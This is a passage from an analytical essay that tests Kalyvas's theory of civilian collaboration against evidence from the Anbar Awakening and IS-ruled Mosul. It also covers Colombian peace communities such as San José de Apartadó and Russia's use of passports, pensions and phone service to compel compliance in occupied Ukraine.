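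It is less clear that the extra troops were necessary. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. The Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq* notes that most of the new brigades went to the Baghdad area and only a small number of extra troops went to Anbar. American troop levels in Iraq were also higher than usual, between 150,000 and 155,000, during the last two failed revolts. The tribes had lacked soldiers who were close enough and willing to defend them, so the change in methods probably mattered more than the reinforcements. Biddle and colleagues also lean toward this view, although they can't separate the effects of the two.

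### A motive and a chance

The loyalty formula, (*p* − *e*)*u* > (1 − *p*)*i*, shows why AQI's abuses and American protection could both be necessary. Suppose a tribesman loses *u* = 100 by dying, and AQI kills 5% of the people who stay loyal (*e*). The share of defectors it kills (*p*) is 50% if nobody protects them and 25% if American soldiers live nearby. Defecting safely is worth *i* = 10 to him if AQI has left his tribe alone, and 60 if it has killed his cousin and taken the tribe's smuggling income.

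| | No protection | American protection |
|---|---|---|
| AQI leaves the tribe alone | Expected loss 45, gain 5: stays loyal | Expected loss 20, gain 7.5: stays loyal |
| AQI preys on the tribe | Expected loss 45, gain 30: stays loyal | Expected loss 20, gain 45: defects |

He changes sides only if he has both a motive and a chance to survive. The early rebels belong in the bottom left of the table, yet they rebelled. They may have expected more American help than they got, or hated AQI more than these numbers reflect.

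Defecting becomes easier once others have done it safely. The former insurgents knew AQI's members, safe houses and bomb workshops, as the Vietcong defector To Van Xiem knew his comrades. Each arrest left AQI less able to punish the next tribe to defect, which lowered *p* for everyone. Kalyvas's model takes control as given, but in Anbar defection weakened AQI's control.

AQI's abuses weren't the only motive for turning against it. In Baghdad, Shia militias were conquering Sunni neighbourhoods, and by mid-2007 they had driven Sunnis out of perhaps half of the largest Sunni area in the city centre. Biddle and colleagues think this danger influenced Sunnis there at least as much as American pressure did, though they had no systematic evidence on what the volunteers were thinking. AQI's abuses are a stronger explanation in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni and where tribes had been trying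 to leave AQI since 2004.

### Counting tips

Most Iraqis who wanted to act against an armed group had no tribe of fighters to bring with them, but they could call a hotline. The authorities ran an anonymous national line and dozens of local ones. Insurgents took these seriously enough to jam them. The national line received more than 5,000 calls a day, three-quarters of which were harassment or death threats.

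*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2016) uses declassified counts of the tips that officials judged useful in 13 provinces over 60 weeks from June 2007. It compares weekly changes in these counts with changes in the number of civilians each side accidentally killed in fighting the week before. Whether a stray bullet or bomb hits a bystander is partly luck, so changes in these deaths should be closer to random than the overall level of violence.

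The authorities received about 0.8 fewer useful tips the following week for each additional civilian whom Coalition forces killed, and about 0.5 more for each one whom insurgents killed. People staying indoors and seeing less after a killing would not explain this difference, because tips should then have fallen whichever side was responsible.

Control of a province rarely changes much in a week, so these results suggest that people adjust their collaboration to how each side behaves, even when control stays roughly the same. The effect is small, though even a single tip could lead soldiers to a bomb factory. When insurgents killed any civilians in a week, they typically killed four, which predicts two more tips. Shaver and Shapiro call this roughly 10% of the weekly mean, but it is actually close to 10% of the median, which was 24 tips. The mean was 212, because a few provinces had very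 high counts.

Coalition killings seem to have had a larger effect on tips than insurgent killings, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps this is because Iraqis harmed by the Coalition could retaliate safely by not calling, while those harmed by insurgents had to risk their lives to inform. Insurgents checked the call records on people's phones at checkpoints, and would almost certainly torture and kill an informer they caught. The effect of insurgent killings becomes statistically uncertain when Shaver and Shapiro also adjust for fighting and deaths in the same week as the tips.

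Wright, Condra and colleagues found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that civilians in Afghanistan also informed on insurgents who had harmed them. This is consistent with the survey in which harm by the Taliban did not increase support for foreign troops, because an Afghan could report the Taliban fighter who had hurt his family without liking foreign soldiers any better.

### Staying in Mosul

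The Sons of Iraq turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI) but did not become loyal to the government in Baghdad. In June 2014 AQI's successor, the Islamic State (IS), captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and some of the city's Sunni residents reportedly welcomed the fighters as liberators.

After government forces retook Mosul in 2017, Mara Revkin, a political scientist and legal scholar, interviewed residents and ran a household survey of "stayers", who had lived there throughout IS rule, and "leavers", who had fled and come back. She published the study as *Competitive Governance and Displacement Decisions Under Rebel Rule* (2021). Ratner's summary of it, *Civilian Decisions in Conflict*, reports that three-quarters of the population was still in Mosul after eight months, although IS had let people come and go in its first months.

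People who thought IS governed better than the Iraqi state had were more likely to stay. Stayers were also more likely to say that IS was fairer in taxing people and providing services. A school administrator told Revkin that in the first six months the city was the cleanest they had ever seen it. But almost all leavers said they had fled largely because they were afraid of IS, and many stayers thought IS was more likely to hurt them if they tried to escape.

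It is hard to infer causes from these comparisons, because money, family ties and ideology also affected who left, and people who stayed had a reason to remember their decision as sensible. But praising IS after its defeat could be risky, so the stayers who did so were probably sincere. The survey also missed people who never returned. By one estimate, as many as 500,000 people fled when IS took the city, yet most of the leavers in Revkin's sample left after the start of 2015, so many of those who rejected IS from the beginning may be missing.

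### How opinions changed

Revkin argued in late 2015 that people judged IS against whatever they had known most recently (McCants and Revkin, *Experts weigh in*). At first, that was an Iraqi government many Sunnis distrusted and a city with a lot of crime and violence. One resident recalled, "We had bombings and assassinations almost everyday. Now we have security." IS began by restoring water and electricity and arresting thieves. Its preachers politely encouraged people to give up smoking and drinking.

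IS then became harsher. It introduced corporal punishment for smoking and drinking, and charged heavy taxes and fees for services it had initially provided free. By this time people were comparing IS unfavorably with its own first months. Many had also expected it to collapse quickly, and could tolerate a few months of hardship but not years.

Revkin thought that the quality of services might not have fallen much, and that people were angry mainly about what they had to pay and endure. Al-Monitor's *Services improve under IS in Mosul* (2015) reported that some residents saw an improvement, but *Injury and death during the ISIS occupation of Mosul and its liberation*, a study based on a household survey, describes deteriorating services and a complete halt to electricity generation. The accounts may refer to different times. IS did not cause all of the hardship, since its enemies' air strikes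 also made life more dangerous.

### What obedience hid

Outward behaviour showed little sign of these changes. Revkin and Ahram found that people overwhelmingly complied with IS's rules as it became more repressive. Like the rice farmer's conduct in Hiep Hoa, this could have come from belief or fear, so Revkin and Ahram looked for other evidence, including whether people complained to IS. In the Syrian town of al-Bab, for example, IS executed one of its own traffic policemen after civilians complained that he was extorting money. Such cases suggest that some people expected IS to follow its own rules.

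Revkin argues in *Does the Islamic State Have a "Social Contract"?* that cooperation with IS was closely related to how legitimate people thought its institutions were. Revkin and Ahram put more weight on force and conclude that most of the civilian response reflected domination. Both arguments can be partly right, because people who approved of IS early on may have obeyed mainly out of fear two years later.

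The loyalty formula shows why such a change can remain invisible. Rearranged, it says that people defect only if *i*, their gain from doing so safely, is greater than

(*p* − *e*)*u*/(1 − *p*)

With *u* at 100 and *e* at 5%, if IS catches and kills 80% of defectors, residents defect only if *i* is above 375, so practically nobody does. If an approaching army reduces IS's chance of catching them to 20%, *i* only has to be above about 19. If 10% of residents want IS gone enough to pass that lower threshold in its first year and 70% do by its third, the city would look equally obedient in both years before the army approached, but seven times as many people would help the army if it arrived in the third. Careless killing would raise *e*, so even more people would help.

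Control still keeps people from defecting, as Kalyvas claims, but abuse increases the number who will defect as soon as it is safe. The evidence for this addition to his model is better from Anbar than from Mosul. Tribes in Anbar had repeatedly tried to leave AQI, and did so in large numbers once they had protection. Revkin's work on Mosul shows why people stayed or left and how their opinions changed, but not how many helped the army when it came.

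When Iraqi forces retook Mosul, they fought differently on each side of the Tigris, which divides the city. In the east, elite troops fought from house to house with little air support and took heavy losses to spare civilians. In the west, less disciplined police units led the ground fighting, with far more bombing and artillery. Krick, Petkun and Revkin (2023), in *Civilian Harm and Military Legitimacy in War*, compared the two sides using a survey of 1,458 residents. People in the west rated the forces that had freed them 9% to 15% lower on questions about legitimacy than people in the east did. The gap remained among households that had suffered similar harm. Krick and colleagues can't rule out that other differences between the two sides explain the gap, but the result suggests that people who are glad to be rid of one ruler still judge the next by how it fights.

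## Colombia: villages that refused every armed group

In early 1987, paramilitaries called together the peasants of La India, a village on the Carare River in central Colombia, and gave them about 15 days to choose whether to join the paramilitaries, side with the guerrillas, leave or be killed. The guerrillas were the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), who had controlled the area for years. The villagers told both groups that they would help neither, unlike the tribes in Anbar, who escaped one armed group by allying with another.

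These villages practised noncooperation, a community's organised refusal to help any armed actor. Kalyvas's model mostly covers which side people help, so it explains little about people who organise to help no side.

### An association that investigated accusations

Not everyone in La India wanted to resist peacefully. As Masullo (2020) describes in *Civilian Contention in Civil War*, Josué, probably the village's most influential leader, suggested taking up arms. A local pastor replied, "The Adventists don't kill." About 35% of the villagers were Adventists, and Josué knew that resistance would work only if almost everyone took part, so he dropped the idea.

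The villagers founded the Peasant Worker Association of the Carare River (ATCC) and held open talks with every armed group. The commanders agreed to try to leave the villagers out of the war. In return, villagers could not help any side, including by informing. Fighters could still pass through the area and spend the night there, but not in members' houses.

The agreement included a joint procedure for investigating villagers accused of breaking the rules. One person who had been accused said in 2007 that without the association's mediation, "I'd be dead now," according to Kaplan's *The Institution of the ATCC* (2017).

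An armed group can benefit from these inquiries because it often can't tell who is informing on it. Suppose, as in the simplified version of Kalyvas's model, that a group loses 0.5 if an informer gets away and another 0.1 if it kills an innocent person by mistake. If it picks the right suspect only 30% of the time, its average loss from killing a suspect is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the association can stop four out of five informers, the group's average loss from leaving the matter to the association is only 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. But if the association can stop only one in ten, that loss is 0.45, and the group does better to kill the suspect. The arrangement therefore protects villagers only while armed groups believe that the association can enforce its rules.

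This approach didn't always protect the villagers. In 1990, gunmen killed three of the association's main leaders, including Josué. The survivors decided not to accuse anyone publicly and tried to get closer to the people who saw them as enemies. Masullo found that the association was still talking to armed groups 30 years after its founding.

### Does organising reduce violence?

Oliver Kaplan, a political scientist who did fieldwork with the ATCC, examines how the association's inquiries helped to protect people accused of collaborating (Kaplan 2013). In *Resisting War* (2017), he combines fieldwork with statistical analysis and argues more generally that well-organised communities can limit violence. For example, they can settle disputes before anyone takes them to an armed group, or they can negotiate with armed groups, protest against them or deceive them.

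The inquiries plausibly save lives, because they interrupt the process that turned private feuds into killings in Greece. A man who denounces his neighbour to get his land is much less likely to succeed if people who know them both investigate the accusation.

Estimating how many lives organising saves is harder. Counts of killings can miss the association's successes, because an accusation it defuses doesn't show up in them. On the other hand, violence can destroy organisations. If paramilitaries kill every member of a village council, the village will look both disorganised and violent, even if the council could never have protected anyone.

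Earlier violence also affected who was left to lead the ATCC. Repression had killed or driven out many of the region's left-wing politicians before 1987. One of the association's founders said most of those who remained had survived because they weren't "rebellious". Armed groups may have found such people easier to talk to, so the ATCC's methods might not have worked elsewhere.

### San José de Apartadó

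The villagers of San José de Apartadó, in the banana-growing region of Urabá in northwestern Colombia, were more confrontational in their refusal. For his study of the village, *The Power of Staying Put* (2015), Masullo interviewed residents who remembered the FARC's rule in the 1980s as peaceful. Many people had obeyed the guerrillas, and some had joined them. In the mid-1990s paramilitaries began to take over, often with the army's help, and killings became frequent. About 800 villagers marched to the nearby city of Apartadó to demand protection. They went home after negotiating with a government-backed commission, and then gunmen killed some of their leaders.

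Most residents fled. On 23 March 1997, those who had stayed declared themselves a peace community, without consulting any armed group. They used fences, flags and billboards to mark off areas closed to all fighters, including soldiers and police. Members promised not to carry weapons, give supplies to any armed group or ask one to settle a dispute.

The attacks began five days later. Armed groups killed 47 members in the first nine months. Masullo gives figures of about 1,000 and 1,500 founders, while the government's victims agency gives 500 in *Conmemoración masacre San José de Apartadó* (2026). On these figures, 3% to 9% of the community was killed in those nine months. Peace Brigades International, which sends volunteers to accompany threatened activists, had counted 210 assassinations by the community's fifteenth anniversary. The FARC killed some members, but another count attributes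 130 of 150 killings up to October 2005 to the paramilitaries and the army.

In February 2005, soldiers and paramilitaries killed eight people in two of the community's hamlets, including a prominent leader and at least three children. The government then decided to open a police station in San José. The members thought this would make the village a target, so they left their homes and rebuilt the community on farmland nearby. Courts have since convicted several army officers and 20 paramilitaries over the massacre.

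The ATCC contacted commanders before making any public accusation, while San José publicised every killing in Colombia and abroad. Comparing the two does not show that the ATCC's quieter approach was safer, because San José was in a more dangerous position. It lay on a route for smuggling arms and drugs, and in 1991 more than 90% of its voters had backed a left-wing party that the FARC had helped to found. The paramilitaries wanted to drive out people they considered disloyal, so they would probably have attacked San José whatever it declared.

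### When helping nobody is the safest choice

Masullo argues that people in San José refused to cooperate with any armed group because cooperation no longer kept them safe. One villager said the guerrillas killed people who sided with the army, and the army or the paramilitaries killed people who sided with the guerrillas.

We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose that anyone who helps one side has a 20% chance of being killed by the other. Someone who helps neither has an 8% chance of being killed by each, or about 15% in total, so refusing both is safer. Now suppose the paramilitaries drive the guerrillas away. The risk for people who help the paramilitaries falls to 2%, but anyone who refuses still faces an 8% risk. People who care only about safety will then start to cooperate with the paramilitaries.

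Refusal should therefore be most attractive in evenly contested villages, where, according to Kalyvas, neither side can protect its supporters. Masullo's thesis, *A theory of civilian noncooperation with armed groups* (2017), similarly predicts that noncooperation is more likely where control is shifting and violence against civilians has recently risen. Both conditions held in San José and La India.

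San José also supports Kalyvas's distinction between attitudes and behaviour. Many people there had sympathised with the left for decades, but they stopped helping the FARC when it became too dangerous.

However, most communities in this position don't refuse. Masullo found that many Colombian villages had considered refusing but few could carry it out. People in San José had years of experience in trade unions and peasant associations. The Catholic Church gave them advice and safe places to meet, and foreign volunteers later came to live with them. Many of those who stayed also couldn't afford to leave, and one said they would starve anywhere else.

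Masullo thinks ideas influence the form refusal takes. In the town of San Carlos, students who opposed both the paramilitaries and the FARC never announced it. They defied the armed groups' night-time curfew by inviting people into the street for board games and hot chocolate, and attendance grew from about ten people to 50. Their advisers in the Church favoured reconciliation over protest, and the killing of an earlier generation of activists had taught the town to avoid open defiance. San José's leaders, who had learned organising in left-wing movements, chose open confrontation.

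This explanation fits the three campaigns well, but Masullo developed it by studying them, so they can't also be used to test it. And since all three communities resisted, comparing them can't show why most others didn't.

San José is more of a problem for another of Kalyvas's predictions, that contested villages should be fairly peaceful. The village was very violent while the two sides fought over it, and some of the violence was selective. In September 1996, for example, paramilitaries took four local leaders from their homes and killed them while other residents watched.

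One possible reason is that control was changing quickly rather than evenly balanced. In his 2012 review, Kalyvas discusses research by Claire Metelits and Jennifer Ziemke, who argue that armed groups treat civilians worse when they face a rival or lose ground. The FARC became more violent towards civilians in San José once the paramilitaries arrived. But Kalyvas's five zones describe who controls a place at one moment, so his original model doesn't include this effect.

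### Who settles the disputes

Refusing all cooperation is an extreme way to resist. Communities can also accept an armed group's control but keep it out of most of their affairs. The political scientist Ana Arjona studied this in *Rebelocracy* (2016), which distinguishes three situations in places where an armed group is present:

- In a rebelocracy, the group governs broadly. As well as providing security and collecting taxes, it may judge disputes, regulate trade and tell people how to behave.
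- In an aliocracy, or "rule by others", the group deals with security and taxes and leaves the rest to local people.
- In disorder, neither the group nor the civilians follow stable rules.

Arjona found that armed groups govern less deeply where local institutions are effective and people consider them legitimate. Institutions for settling disputes are especially important. If a village has no working court, an armed group can win people over by ruling on stolen cows and broken fences, and it also learns who is quarrelling with whom. Where a respected village board already settles disputes well, people have little need for an armed group to do it, and a group that tries to replace the board risks uniting the village against it.

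Her evidence covers more than 100 pairings of an armed group with a community, some chosen at random, according to a 2018 LSE review of the book. She also compared three communities in a natural experiment and used data on individual recruits. This evidence is much broader than a few famous peace communities can provide. It is still hard to separate the effects of good institutions from the effects of whatever produced them, since people who trust each other may be better both at running a village court and at standing up to guerrillas.

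*Preventing rebel resurgence after civil war* reports an experiment that partly avoids this problem. The experiment evaluated ComunPaz, a programme to improve security and justice in areas the FARC had once dominated. The programme improved local dispute resolution and seems to have reduced people's trust in and reliance on armed groups. The experiment took place after the FARC's peace deal, when refusing an armed group's help was probably less dangerous, but it supports Arjona's view that armed groups benefit when nobody else can settle disputes.

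Arjona's findings limit Kalyvas's claim more than they contradict it. In an aliocracy, people still pay the armed group and don't help its enemies, as he would expect. But two groups with equally firm control can get very different levels of obedience, depending on what villagers already do for themselves.

### Names from defectors

Armed groups relied on villagers to tell them who was helping the enemy, so the ATCC had something to offer them. The paramilitaries in the city of Barrancabermeja needed such a deal less because guerrilla defectors gave them names, even in neighbourhoods the guerrillas nearly controlled. A family there could end up on a defector's list even if it refused to speak to anyone.

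Gonzalo Vargas collected detailed data on control and killings in the city as the paramilitaries took it over from the FARC and another guerrilla group, the ELN. According to Kalyvas's summary, some of Vargas's findings fit the model. As the fighting went on, violence shifted from indiscriminate to selective, especially on the paramilitaries' side.

The guerrillas' behaviour is harder to explain. Their violence was selective even where they had little control and where the two sides were about equal. They also killed far fewer people than the paramilitaries and relied more on kidnapping and seizing property. Kalyvas's model covers only killings, so it leaves out most of this. The paramilitaries' use of defectors may also explain why the guerrillas killed so few people. Because they had defectors, the paramilitaries didn't need informers in guerrilla neighbourhoods, so the guerrillas had few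 informers to punish.

These findings are more about where armed groups get their information than about whether control produces collaboration. They also come from one city, and Kalyvas suggests that information may cross boundaries of control more easily in cities than in the countryside.

### San José under one dominant group

The strongest evidence against Kalyvas is that San José kept refusing to cooperate with armed groups after its area stopped being evenly contested. Its members now live among paramilitaries who face little competition, mainly the Gaitanist Army of Colombia (also known as the Gulf Clan), which grew out of earlier paramilitaries. Kalyvas's model would predict that nearly everyone cooperates under such firm control.

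Most of the Peace Community's neighbours obey the paramilitaries. The community's statement of 13 March 2026, *Threats and Controls Dressed up as Peace Dialogs*, described people following the paramilitaries' rules to survive. The paramilitaries had forbidden peasants to slaughter cattle or sell the meat, summoned people to compulsory meetings, and fined some of them. The community has an interest in drawing attention to such abuses, but it would have little reason to exaggerate how obedient its neighbours are.

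Members of the San José community have accepted extra danger for almost thirty years. The FARC killed three men in 1997, and the statement honours them as martyrs who gave their lives "in opposition to collaboration with armed actors." Kalyvas allows for martyrs, but he expects them to be isolated individuals. In San José, the members built a community with its own school and farms and an elected council that replaced leaders when armed groups killed them.

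The members are not defectors in Kalyvas's sense, because they don't help the paramilitaries' enemies, so they don't contradict his prediction that people rarely defect under firm control. But armed groups may not distinguish between refusing to cooperate and helping the enemy. A month after the 2005 massacre, President Álvaro Uribe said that residents had accused some of the community's leaders of helping the FARC.

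The community also depends on outsiders to deter armed groups from killing its members. Foreign volunteers still accompany members, who in November 2025 were growing corn, rice and cocoa in the two hamlets where the massacre took place, according to PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies Peace Community of San José de Apartadó* (2025). Even with this protection, the community says, paramilitaries killed two more of its members in March 2024.

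According to the community, paramilitaries told residents of one hamlet in October 2025 that they had spared the community's members only because of their own peace talks with the government. The statement of March 2026 says that the death of a man known as "Gonzalito" had since stalled the talks. Abelardo de la Espriella became Colombia's president later that year, and killings of activists continued. Justice for Colombia's *Colombia human rights update September 2026* counted 121 nationwide in the first nine months of the year. The Gulf Clan also remained active around San José. On 31 July, its members threatened four journalists in the city of Apartadó, the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *4 local journalists threatened by Colombia's largest drug-trafficking group* (2026).

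## Occupied Ukraine: compliance through passports, pensions and phones

People in Russian-occupied Ukraine depend on the occupiers for pensions, medicine and phone service, and the occupiers require a Russian passport for almost all of these. The peace community in San José, by contrast, can refuse every armed group partly because it has its own farms and school.

Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory is part of a war between states, not a civil war. Kalyvas's model is still relevant to it, because residents have to decide how far to cooperate with armed outsiders who rule them, and some of his evidence came from Ukraine under German occupation. Away from the front, Russia's control is close to complete, so the model predicts that nearly everyone will comply and very few will help Ukraine. The occupation also shows in unusual detail how a ruler can use everyday services to make people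 comply.

### From an offer to a requirement

Russia's policy of granting citizenship en masse, known as passportisation, began in Crimea, which Russia annexed in March 2014. It declared everyone living there a Russian citizen and gave them a month to refuse in writing. People who refused lost free health care and had trouble finding work and registering their address, according to *Why do Ukrainians living under occupation obtain Russian passports?* (Dovhopiata, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian human rights group ZMINA.

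After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russia claimed to annex four more regions: Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. At first it mostly made Russian passports easy to get. Few people wanted them, ZMINA's advocacy director Alena Lunova said in Meduza's *‘I took a Russian passport to live’*, which summarises interviews by BBC News Russian. The authorities then made passports necessary for one part of life after another. In the city of Rubizhne, they gave food and other aid to anyone in July and August 2022, but in September they limited it to people with Russian passports. Ukrainian cash machines no longer worked there and Kyiv couldn't pay pensions, so one resident's elderly relatives gave in and took Russian passports.

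In April 2023, President Vladimir Putin decreed that Ukrainians in the four regions had until 1 July 2024 to become Russian citizens or "legalise" their presence as foreigners. Those who did neither faced deportation. The Kremlin later moved the deadline to the end of 2024 and then to 10 September 2025, according to *Forced displacement from territory of Ukraine occupied by the Russian Federation* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Kremlin Using Passportization to Russify Ukraine’s Occupied Territories* describes what followed.

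| Daily need | What people without a Russian passport faced |
|---|---|
| Pensions and benefits | No payments |
| Health care | No valid insurance; some people with diabetes couldn't get insulin |
| Work | Dismissal, or no chance of being hired |
| Banking | No new accounts |
| Phones | No SIM cards; in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk, customers who hadn't shown a Russian passport by the end of November 2025 lost service in December |
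| Housing | No way to register ownership, so officials could declare a home abandoned |
| Travel | Searches at checkpoints; since January 2026, children under 14 can't cross the border on a birth certificate |

The housing rules also affect people who have left. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), a UN News story of 30 November, describes the case of Mariia, who fled Mariupol in 2022 and later learned that the authorities planned to take her flat. They rejected the representative she sent, and when she tried to go herself, officials at a Moscow airport barred her from returning for 25 years. UN monitors have counted more than 56,400 homes that the authorities list as "ownerless". The legal owners have 30 days to appear in person and must hold Russian citizenship. Courts had transferred at least 6,500 properties to local governments before Russia dropped the requirement for a court ruling in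 late 2025, which made later seizures harder to count.

These services don't have to be good to give the occupiers power. *From Oleshky to Mariupol, the humanitarian crisis across Russian-occupied Ukraine deepens* (Taradiuk, 2026) reported failing water and electricity systems and a shortage of qualified doctors across all the occupied territories. But a patient who needs insulin still depends on the local hospital, however badly it is run, because nobody else nearby can supply it. Under the hearts-and-minds theory, by contrast, a ruler who governs this badly should lose people's help.

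### Why people gave in

Sofiia, a 19-year-old from Donetsk, told Dovhopiata that her school wouldn't give her a leaving certificate until she had a Russian passport. She needed the certificate to enrol at a Ukrainian university, and the passport to get out of occupied territory. Ivan, who has HIV, took a Russian passport in 2023 because he couldn't get his pills in Mariupol without one. He told the BBC that he still felt "hurt and ashamed".

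In the loyalty formula, punishment is a risk, but people who refuse a passport are almost certain to be penalized, because they reveal their refusal whenever they ask for a doctor or a pension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing these services would do a widow 40 units of harm, and that the shame of taking a passport would do her 15. She would take the passport, but if her son abroad sent enough money to reduce the harm of losing services to 10, she would refuse it. Sofiia likewise said that living without a Russian passport was impossible without help from relatives or someone else.

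Young men who take a passport also risk conscription, since Russia treats male citizens aged 18 to 30 as eligible. A passport may therefore be worth taking for a pensioner but not for a young man. A 21-year-old from Zaporizhzhia region told OHCHR that he took one so that he could move around. The authorities then told him to register for military service, and he fled.

### What 3.5 million passports show

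In March 2025 Russia's interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, announced that Russia had issued 3.5 million passports to Ukrainians since 2022. If the figure is roughly right, the occupation administration reached millions of people, and most of them found the consequences of refusing too severe. But officials had an interest in reporting a high number. In January 2025 the interior ministry said it had finished issuing passports in the four regions the month before, yet in March Putin set another deadline for residents who still had none.

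The figure is weak evidence of loyalty, because people can have different motives for taking a passport, as they could for voting and attending rallies in Hiep Hoa. Sofiia used hers to leave for Ukraine. Artem Timofeev, who came from Donetsk, took one to move freely while organising logistics for Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases in 2025.

The share of residents with Russian passports can also rise because people who refuse them leave. If 60 of every 100 residents take a passport, 30 refuse and leave, and ten refuse and stay, the share rises from 60% to 86% (60 of the remaining 70). This probably explains part of the increase, since OHCHR believes that most residents who hadn't taken Russian citizenship had left by December 2025.

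The UN refugee agency surveyed displaced people in Ukraine on whether they would go home if the war ended with Russia still occupying the same territory. Only 6% of those from occupied areas said yes, compared with 26% of those from areas near the front and 42% of those from elsewhere. People who stayed may feel differently. Russia doesn't let UN monitors into the occupied areas, so the monitors rely mostly on people who got out, who probably disliked the occupation more than the average resident does.

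### The force behind the paperwork

Kalyvas lists seven ways in which control produces collaboration, and passportisation uses at least three: benefits, monitoring and coercion. Because they operate together, we can't tell how many people would have taken passports if losing services had been the only penalty. (Groups that control money or phone networks in places where they have no troops make a better test.)

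Coercion certainly played a large part in compliance. One man told UN investigators that security officers had tortured him for days, then said they would bring him back if he didn't get a Russian passport. "I have a Russian passport now," he said. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the Russian authorities told staff to sign contracts with the Russian state company Rosatom or leave. Of the 16 employees OHCHR interviewed, 13 said the Russians had detained them for refusing to comply. At least eight said they had suffered torture or other ill-treatment.

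Since the final deadline, police have also searched for people without Russian passports. Occupation officials said they opened more than 300 cases and expelled more than 40 people in ten days in June 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence reported more raids in early October (Moroziuk 2026, *Russia intensifies pressure on occupied Ukrainians without Russian passports, military intelligence says*).

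The occupiers can see from passport records who has complied on paper, but not who is secretly helping Ukraine. A pensioner who photographs Russian convoys gets the same pension as one who doesn't, unless somebody catches her. The occupiers therefore still face Kalyvas's identification problem, which they try to solve with informers and surveillance.

Some of the informers have little choice. A supervisor told a nurse in Kherson region that an internal order required weekly reports on which staff had Russian passports. In Melitopol, officials pressed a Greek Catholic priest to reveal what parishioners had said in confession, and expelled him when he refused. Others seem to act more willingly. The *Ninth Interim Report on reported violations of international humanitarian law* (2026), from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), describes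 how the authorities detained a couple after a pro-Russian Telegram channel exposed their pro-Ukrainian views. Witnesses also said people had reported university students to the FSB, Russia's security service.

Much of the monitoring is electronic. According to CSIS's *Thresholds of Survival*, a study of the resistance by a Washington think tank, almost all internet traffic passes through points that the FSB watches, and customers must give biometric data to get a SIM card. Russia replaced Ukrainian banks with its own state lenders and made residents change their money into roubles at a poor rate. Then, in September 2025, it introduced Max, an app that combines banking, messaging and public services and shares its data with the surveillance system, so the network that pays pensions can also record whom pensioners call.

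The punishments are severe even for small acts. One witness told ODIHR that a relative was sentenced to nine years in prison for sending about eight euros to the Ukrainian armed forces. Between September 2025 and August 2026, courts in Russia and the occupied territories convicted at least 226 Ukrainian civilians in politically motivated cases, according to ZMINA's *UN reports systematic torture of Ukrainians in Russian captivity and escalating repression* (2026). In August 2026 the UN estimated that Russia was still holding more than 16,000 civilians. Of the 403 former civilian detainees its staff had interviewed, 85% reported torture or ill-treatment (ABC News' *Over 16,000 civilians detained by Russia during the war in Ukraine* (2026)).

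Kalyvas expects little killing under full control, but he allows for imprisonment, so these figures don't contradict him. The arbitrary arrests are harder to fit into his account. An investigator told one older detainee from Kharkiv region that he didn't understand why the man was there. ODIHR thinks Russia has held some civilians mainly to exchange them for prisoners. Such arrests give people less reason to obey, but Kalyvas wouldn't expect a backlash, because Ukraine can protect hardly anyone behind Russian lines. Since late 2022, there has been no direct crossing point into government-held territory.

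### Delay, evasion and the underground

Russia had to move its deadline twice, which suggests that many people were slow to comply, although processing so many applications may have caused some of the delay. Olga, who lived in Melitopol, refused a passport and in 2023 found a doctor willing to treat her in secret. Sympathetic doctors kept such patients' records outside the hospital. Ivan got his HIV medicine through activists' chat groups for a while before he took a passport. People without such contacts had a much harder time.

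Others complied on paper but evaded later demands. Witnesses told ODIHR that men avoided the draft by not answering calls or by living away from their registered address. By Ukraine's count, Russia has opened 340 criminal cases for draft evasion in Crimea since the invasion. dekoder's *KakaoTalk, Krypto, VPN* (2026) describes how families use online and offline loopholes to keep in touch across the front, despite Moscow's efforts to stop them.

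A much smaller number take the greater risk of working for Ukraine, which Kalyvas would call defection. CSIS found that repression had almost ended open protest by 2025, and that most militarily useful resistance consisted of secretly sending Ukraine information for its strikes. In the most effective networks, agents work separately, coordinators give them narrow tasks, and analysts in government-held Ukraine combine the results, so one arrest doesn't expose everyone else.

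Resistance members also burn vehicles, sabotage railways and, in Melitopol, assassinate collaborators. The people CSIS surveyed, who are involved in the resistance, estimated that only about 20% of resistance acts become public, but outsiders can't check this guess. CSIS doesn't estimate how many agents there are. The evidence therefore fits Kalyvas's prediction that few people defect under full control, but can't confirm it.

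Even a few agents can matter a great deal, as the Vietcong's one or two informers in a hamlet did. CSIS recommends recruiting them for their beliefs rather than for money, in line with Wood's finding about the early helpers in El Salvador. Women are especially important, partly because the occupiers notice them less and many have jobs with access to restricted places.

### Where survival ends and collaboration begins

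Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, told the BBC that Kyiv doesn't treat taking a Russian passport as a crime or as evidence of collaboration. In March 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson told residents, "If you need to take some papers — take them," but advised them to leave if they could. Dovhopiata writes that other Ukrainians often call passport holders from occupied areas traitors or spies, and argues that the passports result from coercion, not loyalty to Russia.

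According to the Center for Journalist Investigations' *Pensions for displaced people and residents of occupied territory* (2026), Kyiv requires pensioners who live or have lived in occupied territory to declare that they receive no payments from Russia, and those who hadn't done so by 1 April 2026 had to apply to get their Ukrainian pensions restarted. The rule prevents double payment, but it also makes elderly people choose between the two governments when only Russia can deliver cash to the local post office or bank.

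Working under the occupation can be a crime under Ukrainian law. On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion began, Ukraine's parliament passed a law against collaboration, which Human Rights Watch's *All She Did Was Help People* examines. Someone who voluntarily takes an ordinary public-sector post under the occupiers can lose the right to hold certain jobs for 10 to 15 years, and someone who takes an administrative post can go to prison. The law also covers teaching to Russian standards and doing business with the occupiers. Certain offences can carry a life sentence if they lead to a death or another grave consequence.

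Kyiv has good reasons for such a law. Human Rights Watch accepts that a government may punish people who threaten national security, and that Ukraine may need to do so to meet public demands for justice. Russia also relies on local collaborators to run the occupation. Without managers who report on their staff and neighbours who give names to the FSB, it would need many more of its own people to find those who resist.

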